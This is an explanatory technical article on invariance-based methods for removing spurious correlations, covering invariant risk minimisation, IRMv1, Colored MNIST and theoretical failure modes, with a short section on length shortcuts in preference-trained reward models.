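# Invariance-based methods for removing spurious correlations, from invariant risk minimisation to preference learning

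## What are spurious correlations and what does invariance mean?

A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but is likely to break elsewhere. The usual example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model can sort nearly all of them by the colour of the ground, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) present this as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. It originates in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, for which Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through ClarifAI, a commercial recognition service. ClarifAI recognised a cow on an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but for a cow on a beach it returned "water", "beach" and "seashore" without identifying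 the cow.

Researchers call such features spurious features or shortcuts, and invariance-based methods try to train models that don't rely on them. One family of methods, which includes invariant risk minimisation (IRM), compares data from several sources and keeps the relations that hold in all of them. Another starts with a list of changes to the input that should not matter, and designs the model, or a penalty on it, so that those changes have no effect. Most work on both families is about classification. More recently, some researchers have applied them to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training and have their own shortcuts, such as answer length.

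Beery and colleagues also measured how well a classifier works in new places. They trained it on wildlife photographs from ten fixed cameras in the American Southwest. Its error was 19% on new photographs from the same cameras and 41% on photographs from nine other cameras in the region. The mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each photograph to the animal lowered the errors to 8% and 20%, but the ratio between them grew. The background is evidently not the only cause of the gap, and lighting and camera type may account for some of the rest.

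### Why ordinary training learns the background

Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). The trainer pools all the examples and adjusts the model to minimise its average loss, a number that grows with the size of its errors. ERM doesn't distinguish features of the animal, such as a hoof, from features of the background, such as grass. If the animal is half hidden, the grass adds information about the label, so a model that ignored it would have a higher loss. ERM also uses the background when the animal's shape always determines the label, which is harder to explain. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, found two reasons for this by studying linear classifiers.

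One is geometric. Consider the classifier that separates two classes by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. On images of digits and everyday objects, the more examples such a classifier has to separate by shape, the larger its weights must be. A weight on the background offers a saving: it takes care of the many cows on grass, and the shape weights then have to handle only the few cows on sand. Let q be the size of the shape weights that these exceptions alone require, divided by the size that the whole dataset requires. With the background coded as +1 or −1, the weight w that the classifier puts on it satisfies

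1 − 2√q ≤ w ≤ 1/q − 1.

When exceptions are very rare, q is close to 0 and w is at least about 1, which is enough to reverse the decision when the background changes. When background and label are unrelated, q is near 1 and w is near 0.

The other reason is that gradient descent is slow to undo what it learns in its first steps. At the start of training, every example has roughly the same loss, so each step increases the background weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples whose background agrees with the label. Later steps reverse this, but the background's contribution to the output shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, so in practice some of it remains. To isolate the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues started with image sets in which an added cue was unrelated to the label, then copied the examples where the two agreed until they outnumbered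 the rest ten to one. Copying examples does not change the geometry of the data, but the networks still relied more on the cue.

Shortcuts also tend to be simpler than the features they displace. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that a network learns the spurious feature faster at the start of training if b(2α − 1) > c, where b and c are the strengths of the spurious and the genuine feature and α reflects how often the spurious one accompanies the label. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a result about the whole course of training for a small neural network. Their label is the exclusive-or of two input coordinates, which no linear rule on those coordinates can compute. A third coordinate agrees with the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The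 network learns this third coordinate first, and exponentially fast. Most examples then have a large margin, so learning slows and the network does not learn the exclusive-or, even with enough data to learn it if the shortcut were absent. Accuracy tends to 1 on the examples that fit the shortcut and to 0 on the rest.

That proof works only if λ shrinks towards zero as the number of input dimensions grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that with a constant λ, which is probably closer to most real datasets, the network does eventually learn the exclusive-or but also keeps the shortcut.

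Exceptions in the training set do not prevent this, because a large network can memorise them. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026), by a co-author of the IRM paper, describes the result as a simplistic pattern for the majority of examples plus memorised labels for the minority. The results in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) fit this description. The paper's Waterbirds dataset, made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, has 4,795 training images, of which only 56 show a waterbird on land. A standard network trained by ERM classified essentially every training image correctly. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average, but 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background.

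### Environments and distribution shift

An *environment* is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one country, hospital or camera, with its own distribution of inputs and labels. In the cows-and-camels example of Arjovsky and colleagues, cows stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures in one environment and 90% in another. This difference shows that the link between cows and grass changes with the conditions. The common practice of pooling and shuffling the data discards that information.

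Rₑ(f) denotes the average loss of a model f in environment e. ERM minimises an average of Rₑ(f) over the training environments. IRM is meant to keep down the largest Rₑ(f) across all the environments the model might meet, including ones absent from training. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the data on which the model is used. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy* is accuracy on data from a distribution that differs from the training distribution. Experimenters often create the shift on purpose, for instance by reversing the correlation so that every cow in the test set stands in a desert.

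Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends on which shifts one has in mind. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers on the subject and found that only 12 (4%) used the usual statistical definition, that a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. In 44% of the papers the criterion was whether the correlation generalises, in 36% whether it is relevant to the task, in 28% whether it does harm, and in 18% whether a human would use it, with some papers using several criteria. A correlation can be stable without being causal. For example, the tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so one predicts the other quite well although neither causes the other. Bell and Wang also point out that no correlation holds under every conceivable shift, so researchers who define spuriousness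 by generalisation need to specify which shifts matter, and they rarely do.

### Two senses of invariance

A set of features φ(X) is *invariant across environments* if the label Y depends on those features in the same way in every environment, so that once φ(X) is known, knowing which environment an example came from gives no further information about Y. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with three variables. X₁ is random noise with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus further noise with variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1. The environments differ in σ². A regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in every environment. A regression on both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 when σ² is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 when it is 20. The second regression fits the training data better, so ERM selects it. In a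 new environment where X₂ is set to a million, its predictions are off by about a million.

A function f is *invariant under a set of transformations* if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every transformation g in the set. For example, a cow classifier would be invariant to replacing grass with sand if that change never altered its answer. Checking this requires the transformations, but no labels or environments.

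Neither property guarantees the other. If 90% of cow pictures showed grass and 90% of camel pictures showed sand in every training environment, the link between background and label would be stable across those environments, but a classifier that used the background would still change its answer when the grass was replaced with sand. Conversely, a classifier that ignores the background might rely on coat colour, whose relation to the label could differ between countries. Lopez-Paz connects the two senses of invariance by treating each environment as the product of one admissible transformation of the learning problem. This leaves open which transformations are admissible, and he says people mostly still make that choice by hand.

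Both properties are also easy to satisfy with a useless model. A model that gives the same answer to every input is invariant under any transformation, and in the three-variable example a regression on no features is invariant across environments. An invariance requirement is therefore useful only when the model must also predict accurately.

### Two meanings of "group"

Papers on transformations use "group" in its mathematical sense, a set of reversible operations, such as the rotations of an image, in which combining any two gives another member of the set. Papers on shortcuts usually use it to mean a part of the data that shares an attribute. For example, the survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a group as a pair of a label and a spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups, and "worst-group accuracy" is accuracy on the group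 where the model is least accurate. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) uses the word in both senses, mentioning "data groups" in its introduction and a compact group of transformations in its method.

Invariance methods are usually compared with Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which uses the subpopulation meaning. It needs a subpopulation label for every training example and minimises the loss of whichever subpopulation currently has the highest loss. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues reached 86.0% worst-subpopulation accuracy with Group DRO, but only by stopping training early. When they trained until the model fitted the training data perfectly, it reached 76.9%.

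### Kernels

A *kernel* is a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs and equals an inner product of their features, k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩. Here φ turns an input into a list of numbers, and the inner product multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, when inputs have two coordinates, the kernel (x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′)² is the inner product of the features (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). These features include the product x₁x₂, which does not have to be computed separately. If the coordinates are ±1, a linear rule can compute the exclusive-or from that product alone. Another common kernel, the Gaussian or RBF kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/ω²), equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width ω. It corresponds to infinitely many features, so in practice people often approximate it with a finite φ. Invariance methods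 use kernels to measure how strongly a model's output depends on an attribute, and to build similarity scores that stay the same under chosen transformations.

### Preferences, reward models and policies

A classifier learns from labels such as "cow". A chatbot's answers often have no correct label, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. A *preference pair* consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a basic three-step pipeline: train a language model to follow instructions, fit a model of human preferences to such pairs, and then optimise the language model against that preference model.

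The model of preferences is the *reward model*. It is usually itself a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the internal representation of the last token into a single number, the reward r(x, y). To fit it, trainers generally adopt the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function (no relation to the σ² above). The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

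loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The difference inside the brackets is the *reward margin*. A margin of 0 gives a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. At a margin of 2 the loss is 0.13, and at −2 it is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the margin, so anything that adds the same amount to both rewards cancels out. This leaves a two-class problem about differences between responses. If the reward were a weighted sum of quality and length, the loss would depend on the difference in quality and the difference in length, each times its weight, and the formula would not distinguish length as the illegitimate feature. Length would then be a spurious feature, as grass is for recognising cows. A reward model's OOD accuracy is the share of pairs from a different distribution in which it gives the chosen response the higher reward.

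In the last step the language model, now called the *policy* and written π, generates responses and training raises their average reward minus a penalty:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model π₀, normally the model from before this step, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) and trains the policy directly on the pairs, so the policy can still learn a shortcut present in them. The KL penalty limits how far a faulty reward can move the policy, but the same divergence incurs the same penalty whether the policy has moved towards better answers or merely longer ones.

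## How does invariant risk minimisation work?

IRM developed from *invariant causal prediction*, a statistical method for finding which of several measured variables directly cause a target variable Y. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced the method in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. If experimenters or nature disturb some of the variables without intervening directly on Y, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same, whereas its distribution given some other set of variables will often change. Data from several environments can therefore rule out many sets of variables as the full set of direct causes.

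In its basic form the method assumes a linear model,

Y = μ + γ·X + ε,

where X is the list of measured variables and the weights γ are zero outside a set S* of causes. The noise ε is independent of the variables in S* and has the same distribution in every environment. For each subset of the variables, the method tests whether a single regression of Y on that subset, with a single distribution of residuals, fits all the environments. It then returns the variables that belong to every subset that passed.

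This procedure limits the risk of false positives. If each test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, S* passes with a probability of at least 95%. Whenever S* passes, a variable outside it cannot belong to every passing subset, so the method returns only genuine causes. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows how the environments came to differ. However, the method can miss causes. With only one environment, the empty subset passes, so the method returns nothing. Peters and colleagues prove that the method can identify every cause if, for instance, there is a separate experiment on each variable other than Y, a condition that most datasets are unlikely to meet.

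### Why subset tests do not suit pixels or text

With p variables there are 2ᵖ subsets to test. A 28 × 28 pixel image has 784 variables and so about 10²³⁶ subsets. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that, even with a linear model and only two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-trivial invariant subset exists. So no algorithm can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which is widely doubted.

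A faster search would help little with images, because individual pixels are the wrong variables. The same pixel shows grass in one photograph and part of a cow in the next, so no subset of pixel positions corresponds to the animal. Text has the same problem, since the tenth word of a review has no fixed meaning. The useful variables, such as the shape of the animal, are complicated functions of the whole input, so a method has to learn them before it can test them.

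The assumption about noise is also restrictive. In the three-variable example of Arjovsky and colleagues, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, the residuals from regressing Y on X₁ have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Invariant causal prediction would therefore reject X₁ alone, which is the correct subset, and given enough data it would reject all four possible subsets.

### The definition of IRM

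IRM learns a representation instead of choosing a subset. In its model, φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. (Arjovsky and colleagues call w a classifier even when the task is regression.) They say that φ *elicits an invariant predictor* if the same w achieves the lowest loss possible with those features in every environment.

For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses, this is the same as requiring that the average label, given the features, doesn't depend on the environment. The requirement applies only to feature values that occur in both environments being compared. The amount of noise around the average may vary, and X₁ in the example satisfies the requirement.

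The full problem is to choose φ and w so as to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ),

subject to the condition that, in every training environment e, w minimises Rₑ(w̄∘φ) over all classifiers w̄.

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and w∘φ means φ followed by w. The sum rewards accurate prediction and the condition imposes invariance. The problem has two levels, because each condition is itself an optimisation problem whose solution depends on φ. Checking a candidate φ would require training a classifier to its optimum in every environment, then doing so again after each small change to φ. This is far too slow for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues derive an approximation, IRMv1.

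### From the constraint to IRMv1

They first turn the condition into a penalty. The objective becomes

Σₑ [ Rₑ(w∘φ) + λ·D(w, φ, e) ],

where D measures how far w is from being optimal in environment e, and λ sets the importance of invariance relative to accuracy. With λ = 0 this is ERM.

The obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and the best classifier for that environment. For squared error and a linear w, there is a formula for the best classifier:

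wₑ = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φY],

where E is an average over environment e, E[φφᵀ] is the matrix of average products of the features, and E[φY] is the list of their average products with the label. But the distance turns out to be a bad penalty. Let the features be X₁ and cX₂, where the number c controls how much of X₂ gets through, and let w = (1, 0), which uses only X₁. In the environment with σ² = 10, least squares puts a weight of 0.91 on X₂. If c is small, it compensates by giving the second feature a weight of 0.91/c. The squared distance is then 1.7 at c = 1, 83 at c = 0.1 and about 8,300 at c = 0.01, before dropping to 0 at c = 0, where X₂ has gone. Gradient descent on this penalty would move c away from the right answer.

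The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, so the next step is to multiply it out:

D = ‖E[φφᵀ]w − E[φY]‖².

The expression inside is zero exactly when w is optimal. In the example, this D equals (cσ²)², which is 100 at c = 1, 1 at c = 0.1 and 0.01 at c = 0.01. It now falls smoothly to 0 as c approaches 0 and X₂ disappears.

Training can still make the penalty D arbitrarily small without making the model any more invariant. If it halves all the features and doubles w, every prediction stays the same but D falls to a quarter of its value, and this can be repeated indefinitely. Fixing w and training only φ prevents this. It loses nothing, because φ can absorb any invertible change to the classifier.

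For linear models, w can even be the number 1, with φ producing a single number. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a weight vector v can come from some representation with a shared optimal classifier if and only if

v·∇Rₑ(v) = 0 in every environment,

where ∇Rₑ(v) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. In other words, scaling all the weights slightly up or down must not change the loss, to first order, in any environment. A scalar w that multiplies the output is enough to check this.

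With squared error and a scalar classifier, the expression inside D is half the derivative of the loss with respect to w. A derivative exists for other losses too, including cross-entropy, which gives the final form:

IRMv1: minimise over φ  Σₑ [ Rₑ(φ) + λ·(dRₑ(w·φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The function φ is now the whole model. As Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) explain in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, w is a dummy that stays fixed at 1, and the gradient of the penalty changes only the parameters of φ. The derivative is nonzero if making all the model's outputs slightly more or less extreme would reduce the loss in an environment. A classifier that relies on grass tends to be overconfident in environments where cows are on grass less often and underconfident where they are on grass more often, and the penalty detects this.

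In practice, trainers estimate the derivative from small random batches of data. Squaring a noisy estimate gives too large a value on average. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the estimates from two separate batches from the same environment.

### The penalty in the three-variable example

When a model has one feature x with weight β, the derivative under squared error is 2β(qβ − m), where q is the average of x² and m is the average of xY. The penalty is therefore zero at β = 0 and at β = m/q, the best weight for that environment. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) gives the same formula up to a constant factor.

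For X₂, q is 2σ² + 1 and m is 2σ². The best weight is 20/21 ≈ 0.952 in the first environment, where σ² = 10, and 40/41 ≈ 0.976 in the second, where σ² = 20. A predictor that uses X₂ alone with a weight of 20/21 has no penalty in the first environment. In the second, the derivative is

2 × 20/21 × (41 × 20/21 − 40) ≈ −1.81,

and its square is about 3.3. For X₁, q and m both equal σ², so the best weight is 1 in both environments and the penalty is 0 in both.

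| Predictor | Total loss | Penalty, σ² = 10 | Penalty, σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ with weight 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| X₂ with weight 20/21 | 1.95 | 0 | 3.3 |
| ERM on both features (weights 0.06 and 0.94) | 1.88 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Always predict 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The spurious predictors have a much lower loss, so λ has to be large before the penalty outweighs that advantage. X₁ alone beats the ERM solution only when λ is above about 41.

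To see which predictors escape the penalty altogether, let a be the weight on X₁ and b the weight on X₂. The derivative is

2σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + 2b².

If this is zero for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, then b must be 0 and a must be 0, which gives the useless predictor, or 1, which gives the causal one. The loss term favours the causal predictor. Two environments are therefore enough here, although their variances differ only by a factor of two.

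This holds exactly only as λ tends to infinity. The penalty is very flat near b = 0, so any finite λ leaves some weight on X₂, about 0.12 when λ is 10,000 and 0.06 when λ is 100,000. The sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues give for a version of this example uses the equivalent of λ = 100,000. The penalty is also not convex in the weights, so for more complicated problems the result can depend on where training starts.

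Other methods that use the same two environments don't find X₁. Minimising the larger of the two losses, much as Group DRO does for subpopulations, puts nearly all the weight on X₂ because the noisier environment determines the solution. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, solutions of this kind are stationary points of a weighted average of the environments' losses, so the method amounts to ERM with the environments weighted differently. It can protect against mixtures of the training environments but not against conditions outside their range. Domain adaptation methods, which often look for features with the same distribution in every environment, would discard X₁ because its variance changes.

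Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRMv1 on larger versions of the example, with ten causes and ten effects of Y and three training environments. In some versions a hidden variable influenced all the others, and in others the model received only a linear mixture of the twenty features. IRMv1 estimated the weights most accurately in all eight set-ups, usually with errors orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the variables, so it rarely used an effect of Y but also missed real causes.

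### When do the training environments suffice?

A predictor that is invariant across the training environments need not be invariant across others. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem for linear models that gives conditions under which it is. They assume that

Y = γ·Z₁ + ε,

where the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. A second set of variables, Z₂, may correlate with Z₁ and with ε in any way, and differently in each environment. The model sees neither set directly. Its input X consists of d numbers that are linear mixtures of Z₁ and Z₂, from which some linear map can recover Z₁.

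Let φ be a linear representation of rank r, which means that it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. The theorem has two conditions:

- The number of training environments is greater than d − r + d/r.
- For every non-zero vector x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε], one from each environment, span more than d − r dimensions.

If both conditions hold and the same classifier on top of φ is optimal in all the training environments, the resulting predictor is invariant across all environments of this kind, including ones that differ greatly from the training data.

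To prove this, let x be the difference between the model's weights and the true invariant weights. If the classifier is optimal in an environment, φ must map that environment's vector E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε] to zero. A representation of rank r can map only d − r dimensions to zero. If x were not zero, these vectors would span more than d − r dimensions by the second condition. So x must be zero, and the model's weights are the invariant ones.

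The second condition requires the environments to be diverse. Splitting one dataset at random does not help, because both halves have the same distribution. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable does produce different environments, but it may also break the relation the method is meant to find. Otherwise the condition is mild, because almost every choice of the environments' covariance matrices satisfies it once there are enough environments.

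The number of environments is the more serious obstacle. With 20 inputs, a representation of rank 10 needs 13 environments and one of rank 1 needs 40. For an image model the count would run to hundreds or thousands, whereas most datasets have a handful of environments. The theorem gives a sufficient number, though, and the true requirement can be much lower. It asks for at least four environments in the three-variable example, where two are enough. Arjovsky and colleagues expect that two will often do, but they were unable to prove a corresponding result for non-linear models. For those, IRMv1 may even accept predictors that IRM itself would reject, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*

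### The causal reading

Z₁ could consist of the causes of Y and Z₂ of its effects, although the theorem doesn't mention causes. Arjovsky and colleagues connect the theorem to causation by describing environments as interventions on a system of cause and effect. An intervention may change how any variable other than Y arises, and may change the noise in Y within a finite range, but it must not change the average of Y given its direct causes.

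Across all the environments that such interventions can produce, the invariant predictor is also the one with the lowest worst-case loss, and it predicts the average of Y given the direct causes of Y. Effects of Y are unsafe to rely on because an intervention can set them to any value, such as setting X₂ to a million. This is also why IRM can extrapolate to any σ² in the example.

The equivalence concerns all possible interventions, but real training environments contain only a few of them. If an effect of Y happens to have a stable relation to Y in the available data, IRM does not penalise a model for using it. Calling an IRM model causal therefore assumes that the environments varied enough.

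Discarding effects also makes predictions less accurate when the intervention it guards against never happens. With σ² = 10, the mean squared error is 10 for the causal predictor and 0.91 for the best regression on both features. Gu and colleagues illustrate the same point with an example in which 95% of cows stand on grass in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant model ignores the background, which probably makes it less accurate wherever more than half of the cows are on grass.

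Cause and effect are less clear for images than for measured variables. Human annotators label a picture after looking at it, so the picture causes the label, and the relation between the two could be the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that ERM may do well on such tasks with enough data and capacity. They consider invariance more useful when the label does not come from annotating the image, such as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

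### Colored MNIST

To test IRMv1 on a neural network, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from MNIST, a dataset of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped it with a probability of 25% to get the final label. They coloured the image red if the final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the colour with a probability of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

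The shape of the digit therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour is the better predictor in the two training environments, where it is correct 80% and 90% of the time, but it is correct only 10% of the time at test. The design depends on the label noise because without it the digit's shape would predict the label perfectly, and ERM would gain less from using colour.

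| Model | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

ERM did much worse than random guessing at test because it had learned to rely on colour. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher at test, without any information about which feature was spurious. Its test accuracy was within about six points of that of a network trained without colour. IRM's outputs were still not perfectly invariant. The same output corresponded to slightly different label frequencies in different environments, especially for extreme outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that there were too few examples at the extremes to estimate such small differences.

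Kamath and colleagues reduce the task to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, which lets them calculate the ideal solutions. With everything coded as +1 or −1 and squared error as the loss, the best weight on the digit alone is 0.5 in both training environments, while the best weight on the colour alone is 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other. IRM and its linear version both use only the digit, with a weight of 0.5. ERM's prediction follows the colour when the two disagree, so it is wrong 90% of the time at test.

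The linear theorem doesn't cover this task, even in its two-bit form, because flipping a label is different from adding independent noise to it. The result is therefore some evidence that IRMv1 can work outside the theorem's conditions, and with only two environments. But the task favours the method, because the only spurious feature was designed to vary between the training environments. IRM also beat ERM in all nine text-classification settings that Grunenwald and colleagues built in a similar way, but results on less artificial data have been mixed.

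## When does invariant risk minimisation fail in theory?

Arjovsky and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for IRM applies only to linear models with enough diverse environments. *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) states that IRM still had few theoretical guarantees four years after its introduction. Many of the theoretical results about IRM show how it fails, and several of these failures led to modified methods.

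### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a classification model in which the label y is +1 or −1 and each feature equals y times a mean, plus Gaussian noise. The means and noise levels are the same in every environment for the invariant features, but vary between environments for the s spurious features. The input is an invertible function of all the features, and the analysis assumes unlimited data. If that function is linear and the number of training environments n is greater than s, IRM finds the best invariant predictor, except in degenerate cases. If the function is linear but n is s or less, IRM's solution uses spurious features.

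IRM can fail when a combination of spurious features is invariant across the training environments. For example, suppose two spurious features have noise with variance 1, and their means are y and 2y in the first environment and 2y and y in the second, where y is the label. Each feature's link to the label changes between environments, but their sum has mean 3y and variance 2 in both. The best weight on the sum is therefore the same in both, so IRM treats the sum as invariant. Suppose there is also an invariant feature with mean y and variance 1, which classifies 84% of examples correctly by itself. IRM's solution uses both this feature and the sum. It classifies 99% of training examples correctly, but only 7% of examples in an environment where the spurious means are −y and −2y.

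With equal noise, a weighted sum of spurious features passes if its mean is the same in every environment. For n environments, this gives n − 1 equations for the s weights, so a non-zero solution exists whenever n ≤ s. A third environment in which both means are y would rule out the sum above. The count agrees with the three-variable example, where two environments sufficed for one spurious variable.

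Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, below the threshold, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy IRM's condition and make fewer errors in training than the best invariant predictor. In their toy calculations, this remained possible until n was roughly s minus the number of invariant features. Their results extend to several later objectives, so changing the penalty doesn't help. Image datasets are unlikely to reach the threshold, so in practice IRM needs luck or a further assumption about which spurious features matter.

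### Invariant only near the training data

In the linear case more environments eventually solve the problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this need not be so when the features are a non-linear function of the input. Their proof constructs a predictor that looks invariant in training and behaves like ERM elsewhere:

1. In the space of spurious features, draw a ball around the mean of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples.
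2. Inside the balls, let φ output only the invariant features.
3. Outside them, let φ output all the features, and use the classifier that ERM would put on top.

With s spurious features and noise of variance 1, examples lie about √s from their mean. At most a fraction e^(−s/8) of them lie outside a ball of radius √(2s) around that mean, which for s = 100 is about four in a million. The predictor therefore matches the ideal one on almost all the training data. Its gradient penalty shrinks with the square of the fraction outside the ball, and its loss on those few examples is lower than the ideal predictor's. Distinguishing the two predictors would take a number of samples that grows exponentially with s.

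In a new environment whose means are far from all the training means, almost every example falls outside the balls, where the predictor is the same as ERM's. If the training environments resemble one another and the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than about 97% of the time. ERM already works when the new environment resembles the training environments, so by this argument IRM offers no improvement over ERM in either case.

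The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists, not that training finds it. A network would have to change its behaviour abruptly at the edge of each ball, and gradient descent may well not produce that. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction also relies on environments that barely overlap, so φ can in effect memorise them.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a related failure that does occur in trained networks. If φ outputs only the environment's identity, no feature value occurs in two environments, so φ satisfies IRM's condition trivially. It also has a low loss if the environment predicts the label well.

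Guo and colleagues provoked this failure by changing Colored MNIST so that 90% of labels are 1 in one training environment and 10% in the other. They used three colours, which indicate both the label and the environment. A parameter ρ sets how often an image has the typical colour for its label and environment. At ρ = 0.9, a model that guesses the environment from the colour, and then the label from the environment, is right 88% of the time in training and 35% at test. A model that predicts the label from the digit's shape is right 75% of the time in both. IRM's test accuracy was 58% at ρ = 0.8 and 49% at ρ = 0.9, while a network trained on greyscale images reached about 73%. Balancing the two classes within each environment did not help. The original Colored MNIST avoids the problem because its two training environments have the same label frequencies and similar colours, so a model can't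 easily tell them apart.

Their repair adds a second penalty, which pushes the features of each class to have the same distribution in every environment. Shape satisfies this, but the identity of the environment doesn't, because it differs between environments even within a class. One version measures the mismatch with maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based distance between distributions. Another trains a second network to predict the environment from the features and the class, and trains φ to make those predictions fail. The second version raised accuracy from 58% to 70% at ρ = 0.8 but made no difference at ρ = 0.9. The added penalty also assumes that each class looks the same in every environment, which would be wrong if, say, farmers in each country kept different breeds of cow.

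### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

IRMv1 tests only whether rescaling the output would reduce the loss, whereas the full IRM condition requires that no change to the classifier would. Kamath and colleagues use a two-bit version of Colored MNIST to show that this difference can matter. The digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, while the colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test, so the digit is the better predictor even in training.

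Every predictor below outputs a number with the same sign as the digit, and the second and third columns give that number's size. The loss is half the squared error, and the IRMv1 row is for an infinitely large λ.

| Predictor | Output if colour agrees with digit | Output if it disagrees | Loss, colour wrong 20% | Loss, 25% | Loss, 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | about 0.3 |
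| IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, and increasing λ makes this worse. Its solution is slightly too confident when colour and digit agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These two errors cancel exactly in each environment, so rescaling all the outputs would not lower the loss, and the penalty is zero.

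More environments of this kind do not help. If a is the output when the colour agrees, b the output when it disagrees, and c the share of examples with the wrong colour, the IRMv1 condition is

a²(0.9 − 0.8c) + b²(0.1 + 0.8c) = a(0.9 − c) + b(c − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in c, so an equation that holds for two values of c holds for every value. There are four solutions: always predicting 0, using the digit alone with weight 0.8, the IRMv1 solution in the table, and that same solution with a and b swapped. IRMv1 picks the one with the lowest training loss. Kamath and colleagues calculate that it would pick the digit alone only if the average c across the training environments were between about 0.29 and 0.71.

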